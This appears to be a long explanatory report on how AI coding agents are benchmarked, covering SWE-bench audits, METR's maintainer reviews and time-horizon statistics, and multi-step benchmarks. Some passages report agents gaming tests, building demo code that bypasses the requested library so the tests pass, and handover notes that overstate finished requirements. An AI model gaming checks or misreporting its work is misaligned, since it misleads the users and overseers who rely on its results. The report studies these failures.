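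Subtracting 30 points from the score therefore doesn't correct it. With 200 broken tasks, the model's success rate on the other 531 could be anywhere from 73%, if it passed every broken task, to 100%. Anyone with the model's results and a list of the broken tasks could calculate the actual rate, but Ganhotra points out that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks.

### Auditors with a stake in the scores

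OpenAI helped create Verified, scored its own models on it and then decided it was no longer fit for use. Anthropic, a competitor, had the highest published score at the time. A company in this position has an interest in blaming the benchmark for its models' failures. OpenAI also selected the 138 tasks in the first audit based on the performance of its own model, o3, so the audit would have left out a task whose tests often rejected another company's correct patches but not o3's.

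The findings may still be right. Readers can check the published examples, and in October 2026 Pro's own makers reported more faults than OpenAI had. But without the labels, outsiders can't tell whether the broken tasks lowered some models' scores more than others'. The audit trail that Ganhotra calls for would include such results and a second score on the cleaner part of the suite.

Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and removed 89, which leaves 642 in the new version. The 480 tasks they changed or removed make up 66% of the suite, but this isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%. Just over half of them had problems with the grading scripts or the environment, such as a script that ran a project's entire test suite, where a crash in an unrelated part could sink a good patch. In 141 tasks, or 19% of the suite, the tests required something that the instructions didn't state.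 (The last round of their review flagged 200 tasks, the same number as OpenAI's agent-assisted review, but the two counts are separate.)

The team's main rule was to change the instructions, not the tests. If a test checked behaviour that the instructions omitted, engineers described the behaviour there without saying how to implement it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, then wrote a solution from the new instructions. The team kept the change only if this solution passed the hidden tests. If the tests themselves were wrong, the team usually removed the task.

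One task asked for a scanner that lists the applications on a Mac. When the scanner couldn't read an application's name, the test expected "Sample", but the instructions were to preserve names exactly, so agents returned "Sample.app". No agent had solved the task before the instructions were repaired to mention removing the ending. Afterwards, all five systems shown in the example solved it. The team examined 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Eighteen had never been solved by any earlier set-up, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. This is good evidence that the earlier failures were due more to the wording than to the agents' ability.

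Claude Opus 5 resolves all but four tasks in the repaired suite (99.4%). The benchmark's makers, who have an interest in keeping it in use, argue that it still separates weaker and cheaper models. They selected 51 hard tasks to compare the strongest models, but even on those the top four systems score too close together to separate. The repairs also make the suite less like ordinary work, as the screening for Verified did.

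### Checking tasks automatically

Human review costs around $100 per task, according to an estimate cited in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (October 2026). The paper presents ExLabel, a system in which a language model learns from earlier human reviews. The model judges a task, compares its verdict with the humans' and writes down a general lesson, which it can look up when judging similar tasks.

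One Django task in SWE-bench calls for a warning that a function is outdated, but the hidden test passes only if the warning uses the maintainers' exact wording. Without earlier lessons, the model rated the tests adequate. It changed its verdict when given the lesson that tests shouldn't require details the task leaves open.

ExLabel wrongly flagged 3.3% of clearly described tasks and 15.1% of tasks with adequate tests. In a suite with 400 adequately tested tasks, a 15.1% rate would mean about 60 false alarms. The rates might be higher for disputed tasks, because the evaluation used only tasks on which all human reviewers agreed.

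Another way to evaluate automatic reviewers is to check whether they agree. *Benchmarks as Software* (November 2026) compares their verdicts on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Claude Code and Codex reached 0.80 when they named each task's main fault or found none. Three cheaper models only had to decide whether a task was faulty, and pairs of them reached between 0.55 and 0.77. High agreement is some evidence that the verdicts are right, but two models can make the same mistake.

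The engineers who repaired SWE-bench Pro rejected the automated audits' complaints about 45 of the 200 flagged tasks. The most common false alarm was a claim that the instructions gave away the solution.

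## 2025–2026: Passing the tests compared with doing usable work

Even a correct grade covers only the program's behavior. In the library example, an agent could correct every reminder by pasting the same date calculation into three files, without adding comments or tests. All forty tests would pass, but a maintainer would probably send the patch back. METR has studied such patches twice, first with its own staff reviewing them and then with maintainers.

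### Would a maintainer merge it?

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had resolved these issues in 1.3 hours on average. The issues came from an earlier METR trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down. The agent passed all the hidden tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff then read 15 of its patches, at most one per issue, and found none that a maintainer could merge without changes.

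Four of the 15 patches passed the tests. None of the four included adequate tests of its own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two were badly written in other ways. One also had a fault in its main function. The 11 patches that failed the tests had these quality problems about as often, so passing the tests indicated little about the quality of the rest of the work. METR estimated that the four passing patches needed an average of 26 more minutes of work each, about a third of the time a maintainer would take to do the whole task. It calls these estimates very rough.

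The tasks don't seem to have been unusually hard, since the same model succeeded about half the time on one-hour tasks in METR's suites. The drop from 38% to zero therefore comes from a stricter standard. But four patches are so few that, even if half of all passing patches were good enough to merge, there would be a one in sixteen chance of drawing four that weren't. Both projects are also stricter about documentation and formatting than many smaller ones.

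In METR's larger 2026 study, four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers weren't told who or what had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them.

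METR treats that 68% as the best achievable result and divides the models' rates by it. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the passing patches. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points.

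The maintainers rejected patches mainly because they didn't properly fix the issue, broke other code, or were poorly written, for example by being long-winded or ignoring the project's conventions. The first two reasons partly reflect weak tests, so only the third shows that correct code can still be unusable. Poor code was a common reason for rejecting patches from Claude 4 Opus, while those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet more often failed to fix the issue. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models of its time. The tests rarely rejected valid patches. Maintainers reviewed failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid one for only one issue.

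The comparison favors the humans because their patches had already been reviewed and revised before the projects merged them, whereas each model had one attempt and no feedback. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it thinks better prompts might fix many of the problems. It found some evidence that scores from maintainers were rising about 10 points a year more slowly than scores from tests, but this mostly disappears if the analysis includes only models that were the best at their release. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025.

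### Passing the tests with the wrong product

An agent can also pass valid tests by building something other than what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild an interactive data table in a different web framework, as a library of reusable parts. The 222 tests operated the table in a browser, through a demo page that was supposed to use the library. A correct library would pass all of them.

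In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests and delivered real but unfinished libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. In another 12 runs, they could run the tests and see the names of those that failed, but not their code. Eleven of these runs ended with 221 or 222 passes. In seven of the eleven, however, the demo page had its own version of at least one major function, such as sorting, instead of using the library for it. One agent wrote no library and put everything in a single file of 1,758 lines.

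To confirm this, the researchers disabled parts of the libraries and reran the tests. One run still passed all 29 tests with the code for resizing columns switched off. Another run that had originally passed all 29 now failed 12, because its page did depend on the library.

The instructions explicitly asked for reusable parts instead of a demo. In runs with access to the tests, GPT-5.5 bypassed the library five times out of six, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so twice out of six. The study covered only one task and two agents, so it can't show how common this is, but it does show that a near-perfect score can mean less when the agent has had access to the tests, even if every test is fair.

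### What developers ask agents for

Benchmarks built from issues also leave out much of what developers want from an agent. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) analysed 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used an agent in JetBrains programming tools. A language model sorted the engineers' roughly 14,000 messages into 16 types.

| | SWE-bench Pro tasks | Developers' messages |
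|---|---|---|
| New features | 54.7% | 18.9% |
| Bug fixes | 39.1% | 25.9% |
| Everything else | 6.2% | 55.2% |

The last group includes planning, reviewing and running code, general programming questions, and requests to explain how the project works. These shares are approximate, since three models agreed on only 76% of the labels. The opening message of a session averaged 31 words, while the median SWE-bench issue has 140. About half of the sessions had a single message, but a third had at least three, and in those the developer often switched between types of request.

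To make SWE-bench Pro more like these sessions, the researchers then split 700 of its 731 public tasks into three messages each and gave them to four models one message at a time. This roughly doubled the cost, but some resolve rates rose and others fell, by little more than they vary between identical runs. Splitting a task into several messages therefore doesn't seem to make it much harder.

The instalments were a mild test, though, because the researchers had written them in advance and together they contained every requirement in the original task. An agent never had to notice that something was missing or ask about it. The mix of requests also differed quite a bit across three public collections of sessions. Slinko and colleagues conclude that no single benchmark can be realistic for everyone, and that benchmark makers should say whose work their benchmark represents.

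### Twenty requests without feedback

In longer projects, a mistake can affect later work. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, reconstructed 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request starts a new conversation, but the agent continues with the code as it left it after the previous request. Hidden tests check the code after each request, and the agent doesn't see the results. A chain is complete if the final code passes all the tests.

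Ten agents completed 95% of single requests on average, but only 51% of the chains. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 67% of them. At first sight this looks like a collapse, but most of it is arithmetic. If an agent has a 95% chance of completing each request, its chance of completing 20 in a row is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

The agents completed 39% of the chains without failing a request or breaking an earlier test, which is close to that figure. The other 12 percentage points are chains in which the agent made a mistake but fixed it by the end. An agent that rarely fails a single request is still likely to make at least one mistake in twenty.

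Within a chain, GPT-6 Astra completed the next request 94% of the time when all its earlier work was sound, but 69% of the time when three or more earlier requests were still failing. Part of this gap exists because the requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder, but agents also failed the same requests 9 to 19 percentage points less often when they started from the human developers' code.

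Cuadron and Gupta blame mistakes that the agents don't notice, rather than poorly written code. When tests had confirmed that an agent's earlier work was correct, the agent completed its next request almost as often as it did on human code, with an average difference of one point. Another agent may therefore be able to build on code that a maintainer would reject for its style. The experiment didn't address whether people could maintain such code.

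The agents were poor at finding the mistakes on their own. When asked whether finished work was correct, they were right 53% of the time. When they were told only that verification had failed and given one attempt at a repair, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. A user who tries out each feature before requesting the next could tell them the same thing, so 51% is probably too pessimistic for supervised work. The requests are somewhat artificial, since a language model wrote them from the hidden tests, and many of the projects are small.

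### Requirements spread across a company

Unlike BOBA-Bench, *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) requires the agent to find out what to build in each of its 101 assignments. Each assignment places the agent in a simulated company with 26 colleagues, all played by a language model. The agent starts with a note of about 200 words, according to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German trade article about the benchmark. The requirements are scattered across documents, old chats and, on average, six colleagues. The agent has eight hours to ask questions, resolve contradictions, write the code and hand it over.

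GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed only eight of the 101 assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% and completed seven. None of the other nine models completed more than one. An assignment is complete only if all its tests pass, which is hard when the reference solution adds almost 3,000 lines of code in 60 files, compared with about 15 changed lines in a typical SWE-bench task.

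On average, Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions about a piece of work to the colleague responsible, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. Its handover notes reported 826 requirements as finished, but 255 of them, nearly a third, failed their tests.

Poor communication isn't the main reason for the low completion rate, however. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra all the requirements at the start, it passed about 79% of the tests, but the number of assignments it completed stayed at eight. The extra information clearly helped, and the all-or-nothing threshold hid the improvement. Some of the remaining failures could also be due to tests that demand unstated details, as audits found in SWE-bench. 3,000 lines is a lot for one day, and there is no human baseline for how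 many assignments a good engineer would finish in eight hours.

Some agents score higher in other simulated companies. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests agents on 56 nine-hour workdays, each with 15 simulated colleagues, nine business systems and a company handbook. To pass, an agent must meet all its responsibilities without doing anything prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models passed fewer than 20%. The work consists of general office duties, with no 3,000-line program to write, so the low scores in SWE-CoWork may be due more to the amount of coding than to the need to deal with colleagues.

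### Freelance projects and the same two models elsewhere

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) evaluates the whole result instead of using tests. It gives agents real freelance projects, not all of them in programming, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects when the index came out. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

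The score on the index rose more than sixteenfold, even though a patch that merely satisfies an automatic check can't pass it. This is strong evidence that agents are getting better at more than passing tests. An agent that fails 59% of projects can't replace a freelancer, but a client who can tell good work from bad might use it for some projects.

Anthropic's post also gives scores of about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the two leading models in SWE-CoWork. Both were tested on BOBA-Bench too, so the measures can be compared on the same models.

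| Measure | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| BOBA-Bench, single requests on human code | 96.5% | 93.2% |
| BOBA-Bench, chains of 20 requests | 66.7% | 53.2% |
| SWE-CoWork, fail-to-pass tests | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| SWE-CoWork, whole assignments | 6.9% | 7.9% |
| Remote Labor Index | about 21% | about 21% |

The gap between roughly 63% and 7% within SWE-CoWork comes entirely from the threshold, because both figures describe the same work and the same tests. The threshold also explains most of the gap within BOBA-Bench. The two benchmarks differ in task, since SWE-CoWork's assignments are much larger and the agent has to collect the requirements. The Remote Labor Index differs in both task and grader, so its 21% can't be attributed to either one. METR's maintainer study best isolates the effect of the grader, because maintainers judged the same patches that the tests did.

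### Do OpenAI's internal data contradict the benchmarks?

AI companies can also measure how well agents do on their staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, examines how much coding agents speed up the company's research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the most quoted result: agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Researchers presumably delegate the tasks they think an agent can handle, so the rate for all their work of that length would be lower.

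Three days later, Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data refute the forecasts based on METR's time horizon. The essay compares time horizons at 80% success. For the same models, it puts the benchmark-based horizon at 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. For the leading models in September, it calculates a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's is about 12 minutes. It also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict.

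Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can grade. METR's messiness analysis points the same way, although the effect it measured was much smaller than 33-fold. The essay lists three objections from critics:

- The benchmark-based horizons aren't METR measurements. Naam estimated them from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and this may be a poor way to do it.
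- Anthropic's models may be far ahead, and the internal data come from OpenAI and Google.
- Some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible.

The third objection matters a lot at an 80% threshold. The agent from the earlier worked example has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6. If 10% of its tasks are impossible for anyone, it has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which it can do only on shorter tasks.

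| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 10% | 93 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 19% | 69 minutes | 46 seconds |

When 19% of the tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon is about 32 times shorter, even though the agent is no less capable. Vague requests and researchers who change their minds would have a similar effect. These problems make work harder to delegate, but they limit people too, and a well-made benchmark deliberately removes them.

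Something like this seems to be happening in OpenAI's own results. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, about ten times the 80% horizon of 12 minutes. For METR's tasks, the ratio was between four and six. The agents apparently fail many short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length.

The evidence therefore supports Naam's warning that a benchmark horizon of a day doesn't mean an agent can reliably do a day of research. The 33-fold gap is much weaker evidence that the benchmark trend is wrong, because the comparison involves a different kind of task, relies on an estimated horizon, and uses the success threshold at which a few requests the agent can't complete distort the result most. Comparing the horizons at 50% success would remove much of the last problem.

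## 2026: Tasks grow too long for human timing

By January 2026, METR's suite contained few tasks that the best agents couldn't do. That month's revision, Time Horizon 1.1, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring contained mistakes or agents could cheat on them. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. Tasks of eight hours or more increased from 14 to 31, but those with measured human times fell from six to five.

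The larger suite made the horizon estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval went from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

### A different mix of tasks, a different doubling time

METR calculated new horizons for 14 models. Some of the figures changed considerably, although the models were the same as before.

| Model | Horizon, old suite | Horizon, new suite | Change |
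|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, the trend became steeper. In the 21 months from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew 16-fold on the old suite and 59-fold on the new one. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the leading models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those since 2024. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR hadn't retested GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so that trend still starts from the old figures.

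METR changed its evaluation software at the same time, but it attributes most of the shift to the tasks and to chance. The added tasks were HCAST tasks that passed METR's quality checks too late for the 2025 paper. METR had no strict rule for choosing them and thinks they differ slightly in difficulty from the rest.

The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth with the new suite, even though two thirds of its tasks were already in the old one. The confidence intervals for the two estimates overlap (129 to 211 days and 107 to 161 days), but this is less reassuring than it seems, because the intervals show how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks.

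### Claude Opus 4.6 nears the top of the scale

In February 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the agent had solved most of the suite.

Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks that each take people about 12 hours, and its chance of success falls as tasks get longer at the same rate as in the earlier example, a slope of 0.6 per doubling. The number of tasks it solves then determines its horizon.

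| Tasks solved | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 20 | 45% | 9.5 hours |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 19 hours |
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 43 hours |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 152 hours |

Each row has three more solved tasks than the one above, but the horizon rises by about 10 hours, then 24, then 109. The last two horizons, 43 and 152 hours, come from extending the curve past the data, and METR's suite had no tasks of those lengths to confirm them. Both also depend heavily on the slope. If it were 0.4 instead of 0.6, solving 15 tasks would imply a horizon of about 80 hours. This is also why the interval for Opus 4.6 is lopsided, running from a little under half the estimate to more than five times the estimate.

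The actual task counts are about as small. METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated human times of more than eight hours. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. That leaves only five that the model never solved.

METR's results also depend on how it fits the curve. According to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR's program had been using a penalised regression, which gives less extreme values but matches the data slightly less well. METR called this a mistake and corrected its measurements on 3 March.

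Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, but concluded that agents were improving faster than expected. In January she had predicted a record of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one in five chance of more than about 40. By March she thought this prediction was much too low. Agents had by then written an imperfect web browser and an imperfect C compiler from very precise specifications, projects that would each take people weeks or months.

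METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original measurements had mostly taken contractors eight hours or less, so METR needed much longer ones. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it included a notice that it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the existing suite. The suite's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, but there are too few of them to support an estimate.

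### A curve in place of the straight line

Longer tasks would extend METR's scale, but they would not necessarily make its steps equal. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models to examine how human time relates to difficulty for AI. They started from a version of METR's formula in which every agent has the same slope:

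$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the chance that agent $j$ succeeds at a task with human time $t$, $\alpha_j$ is the agent's ability, and $\beta$ is the shared slope. METR had already tried this version and found that it predicted results better than the version with a separate slope for each agent. Like the original, it assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount.

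Nguyen and Fithian drop that assumption. In their first model, a curve $f$ converts human time into difficulty:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

The curve can't go down as tasks get longer, but its slope can vary. METR had also tried curves, but it fitted a separate one to each agent and saw no improvement. Nguyen and Fithian use a single curve for all 26 agents, so every agent's results help determine its shape.

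Their second model also gives every task its own difficulty. A task that nearly all agents solve is easy for AI, however long it takes people. The curve then describes the average difficulty of tasks of a given length, and individual tasks can be harder or easier than that average. The model also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs to agree. If runs were independent, an agent would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of tasks. The actual figure is 83%, so a sixth run at a task usually provides little new information.

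The researchers tested the statistical models by fitting them to four fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the remaining fifth, rotating until every family had been in the test group. Both models beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o. Some of their new horizons lie outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest AI models, the curve and the straight line give nearly the same predictions.

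An earlier criticism, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because tasks of equal length vary in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. Nguyen and Fithian's second model includes this variation, but its predictions for the strongest AI models hardly differ from METR's. They should differ clearly if the variation mattered as much as Moss thinks.

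### What a tenfold rise means

The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range differ in difficulty for AI, but the time people need is a poor predictor of which are harder.

Nguyen and Fithian don't explain the flat stretch. One possible cause is the time METR's contractors spent reading instructions and submitting answers, which made short tasks take them longer without making the tasks much harder for agents.

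Because of the flat stretch, a tenfold rise in the horizon can represent very different amounts of progress. Suppose tasks of 3 minutes, 30 minutes and 5 hours have difficulties of 10, 10.5 and 13.8 on some scale, and the slope is 0.6. These numbers are invented, but they follow the shape of the curve. An agent whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes gains half a point of ability, and its success rate on 3-minute tasks rises from 50% to 57%. An agent whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours gains 3.3 points, and its success rate on 30-minute tasks rises from 50% to 88%. METR's straight line would give 88% in both cases.

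This undermines a common reading of the measure. The newsletter Understanding AI divides GPT-5's horizon of around three hours by GPT-2's two seconds and suggests that GPT-5 can do tasks 5,400 times "harder". The tasks take people 5,400 times as long, but the ratio would measure difficulty only if a minute of human time represented the same amount of difficulty everywhere on the scale.

This problem affects METR's chart less than one might expect. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the agents' abilities, $\alpha_j$, and rescaled them to fit METR's chart, the points almost coincided with METR's published horizons and were further from Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected ones. Equal steps on the published chart therefore seem to represent roughly equal gains in ability, and the inaccuracy is in the minutes assigned to models in the flat stretch. The exponential trend isn't in dispute either. Release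 dates aren't used to fit the curve, so the steady rise over time comes from the results.

Nobody knows the shape of the curve beyond a day. If it were flat between two days and two weeks, a slightly better model could appear to jump from a two-day horizon to a two-week one. If it were steep, a large improvement would hardly move the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight line to continue for longer tasks. They also point to other kinds of work where human time predicts success poorly, including understanding videos, which METR examined in 2025.

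### How much errors in human times matter

Nguyen and Fithian treat the human times as correct, even though 29% of them are expert estimates and many others are based on a handful of attempts. ErnestScribbler's robustness check, from late November 2026, treats the times as uncertain, allowing for people's failed attempts, the small number of attempts per task and tasks where METR had only an estimate.

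| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals for horizons widen by 14% |
| Count failed human attempts | Horizons rise by 28 to 47% |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people | Horizons rise or fall by a factor of 2.3 |
| Any of the variations | Doubling time changes by less than 10% |

METR's average human completion times leave out failed attempts. Including them raises the estimated task lengths, and therefore the time horizons. This may overcorrect, since some contractors gave up for reasons unrelated to the task.

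The factor of 2.3 is larger, and it doesn't shrink as METR collects more runs. If the contractors as a group were much faster or slower than the professionals readers have in mind, a horizon of 5 hours could be anywhere from about 2 hours to more than 11. This matters less for forecasts, because a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings. With a doubling time of 131 days, it moves the date at which agents reach a given horizon by about five months, while counting the failures moves it by seven to ten weeks.

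ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, a bias the public data can't rule out. The recorded times for hard tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and the horizons of recent models would be too short compared with those of older ones. The real doubling time would therefore be shorter than METR's estimate. Checking this would require knowing which person attempted which task, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for that data.

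### Week-long tasks

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update on 20 November 2026. It adds some open-ended tasks and others with much longer estimated human times than those in the earlier suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

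The two results are consistent. Going from 12 hours to a 40-hour week takes 1.7 doublings, or a little over six months at that rate, so a model could be expected to reach a week by late August. It also puts the record at about the level that Cotra gave a one in five chance in January.

It is harder to say whether progress has sped up. Press reports compare the 3.6 months with a doubling time of four months on METR's original chart, but the original long-run figure was seven months, and four months is closer to the pace since 2023. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is shorter than the 131 days that Time Horizon 1.1 found for models since 2023, though within that figure's confidence interval, and longer than the 89 days for models since 2024. The change in January had already shown that a new mix of tasks can shift the doubling time by this much.

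The human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. Measuring them would be expensive. At the $100 an hour METR paid its contractors, four successful attempts at a 40-hour task would cost $16,000 before bonuses, and four failed attempts of the same length would double that. But estimates can be far off, as METR found when its engineers attempted tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

Such errors could greatly change estimates of the recent pace. If the horizon goes from 12 hours to 40 in six and a quarter months, its doubling time is 3.6 months. But the doubling time would be 2.3 months if the tasks labelled as 40 hours really take people 80, and 8.5 months if they take 20.

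ProgramBench, another suite of long programming tasks, has no human completion times. Its results can still show which agent does best, and they aren't affected by errors in estimating those times. Nguyen and Fithian's approach could also be used to calculate agents' abilities from the results, since it requires only a record of which agent solved which task. But nobody could convert those abilities into hours, or tell whether an agent that failed a task had failed at a week's work or a year's.

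### Tasks that need judgement

METR's update also includes tasks that a program can't grade. In one, models design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers score the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

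The models are nevertheless getting better at designing evaluations. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", after rating every model "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The new rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can pass METR's bar without being good enough for its researchers to use.

If the time horizon is measured only on work that a program can check, it may keep doubling while agents improve more slowly at choosing what to research or deciding whether a result is convincing. One design task and one philosophy task are far too few to measure the difference. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tasks but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

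Measuring progress on them is also harder in principle. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". METR can time a person who designs an evaluation, but the time is little evidence of whether the design is good. The move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" took a year, and neither rating converts to a number of hours or a doubling time.

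## 2025–2026: Whether scores from different suites can be compared

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview resolved 93.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 77.8% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. According to Anthropic's system card, both figures are averages of five runs at the maximum reasoning effort. The model, tester and settings were the same, so the 16-point gap must come from differences between the suites or from how well the settings work for each one.

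When SWE-bench Pro came out in 2025, the best models scored about 23% on its public tasks and over 70% on SWE-bench Verified, according to Scale AI. Some critics treat such a gap as evidence of contamination. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, conclude that a Verified score was "to a material degree, a measure of training configuration", though they concede that Pro's tasks are also harder. They wrongly attribute the 23% to private code that no model could have seen, when it comes from the public part of the suite, whose projects anyone can download.

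### Why subtracting the scores doesn't measure contamination

Two scores aren't enough to distinguish between several possible causes. Each row of this table gives an invented explanation that fits Claude Mythos Preview's results, rounded to 94% and 78%.

| Explanation | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Pro's tasks are harder | 94 | 78 |
| Verified's solutions leaked | 78 + 16 from memory | 78 |
| Pro's tests reject good patches | 94 | 94 − 16 lost to bad tests |
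| A mixture | 86 + 8 from memory | 86 + 4 from memory − 12 lost to bad tests |

In the mixture, memory adds 4 points more on Verified than on Pro, which is a quarter of the gap between the two scores. It adds nothing in the first and third rows.

The gap also depends on the model. The following scores come from the April system card and Anthropic's June system card for Claude Mythos 5.

| Model | Verified | Pro | Gap |
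|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 53.4% | 27.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% | 19.4 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% | 16.1 points |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% | 15.2 points |

The gap between Verified and Pro scores shrank by almost half in a few months. This may simply be because no score can exceed 100%, so a model that resolves 95% of Verified has much more room to improve on Pro. The gap probably doesn't measure how much Verified had leaked, since its tasks stayed public while the gap narrowed.

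### Harder, leaked and broken tasks

There is good evidence that Pro's tasks are harder. They tend to require larger changes across several files, and more than half ask for new features, compared with 9% in Verified. They also cover four programming languages instead of one, but this probably matters less. Claude Mythos Preview scored 87.3% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine languages, and that is closer to its Verified score than to its Pro score.

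To estimate how much memorisation affected the scores, Anthropic had a Claude model compare each patch with the gold patch and judge how likely it was that the agent had memorised the solution. The model ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic also checked for copied comments. It removed a task if any attempt by any of the models looked suspicious, which at its reference setting removed 8 to 15% of each suite. Claude Mythos Preview's success rate stayed roughly the same on the remaining tasks, so the suspicious tasks can't explain most of the 16-point gap. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points.

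This is better evidence than the gap between suites, but it isn't conclusive. The check, like the one in SWE Atlas, can miss partial memories, and Anthropic was testing its own model. The suspicious tasks also seem harder than the rest, because the older Claude models did worse on them. Claude Mythos Preview didn't do worse on them, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may have memorised some of the solutions.

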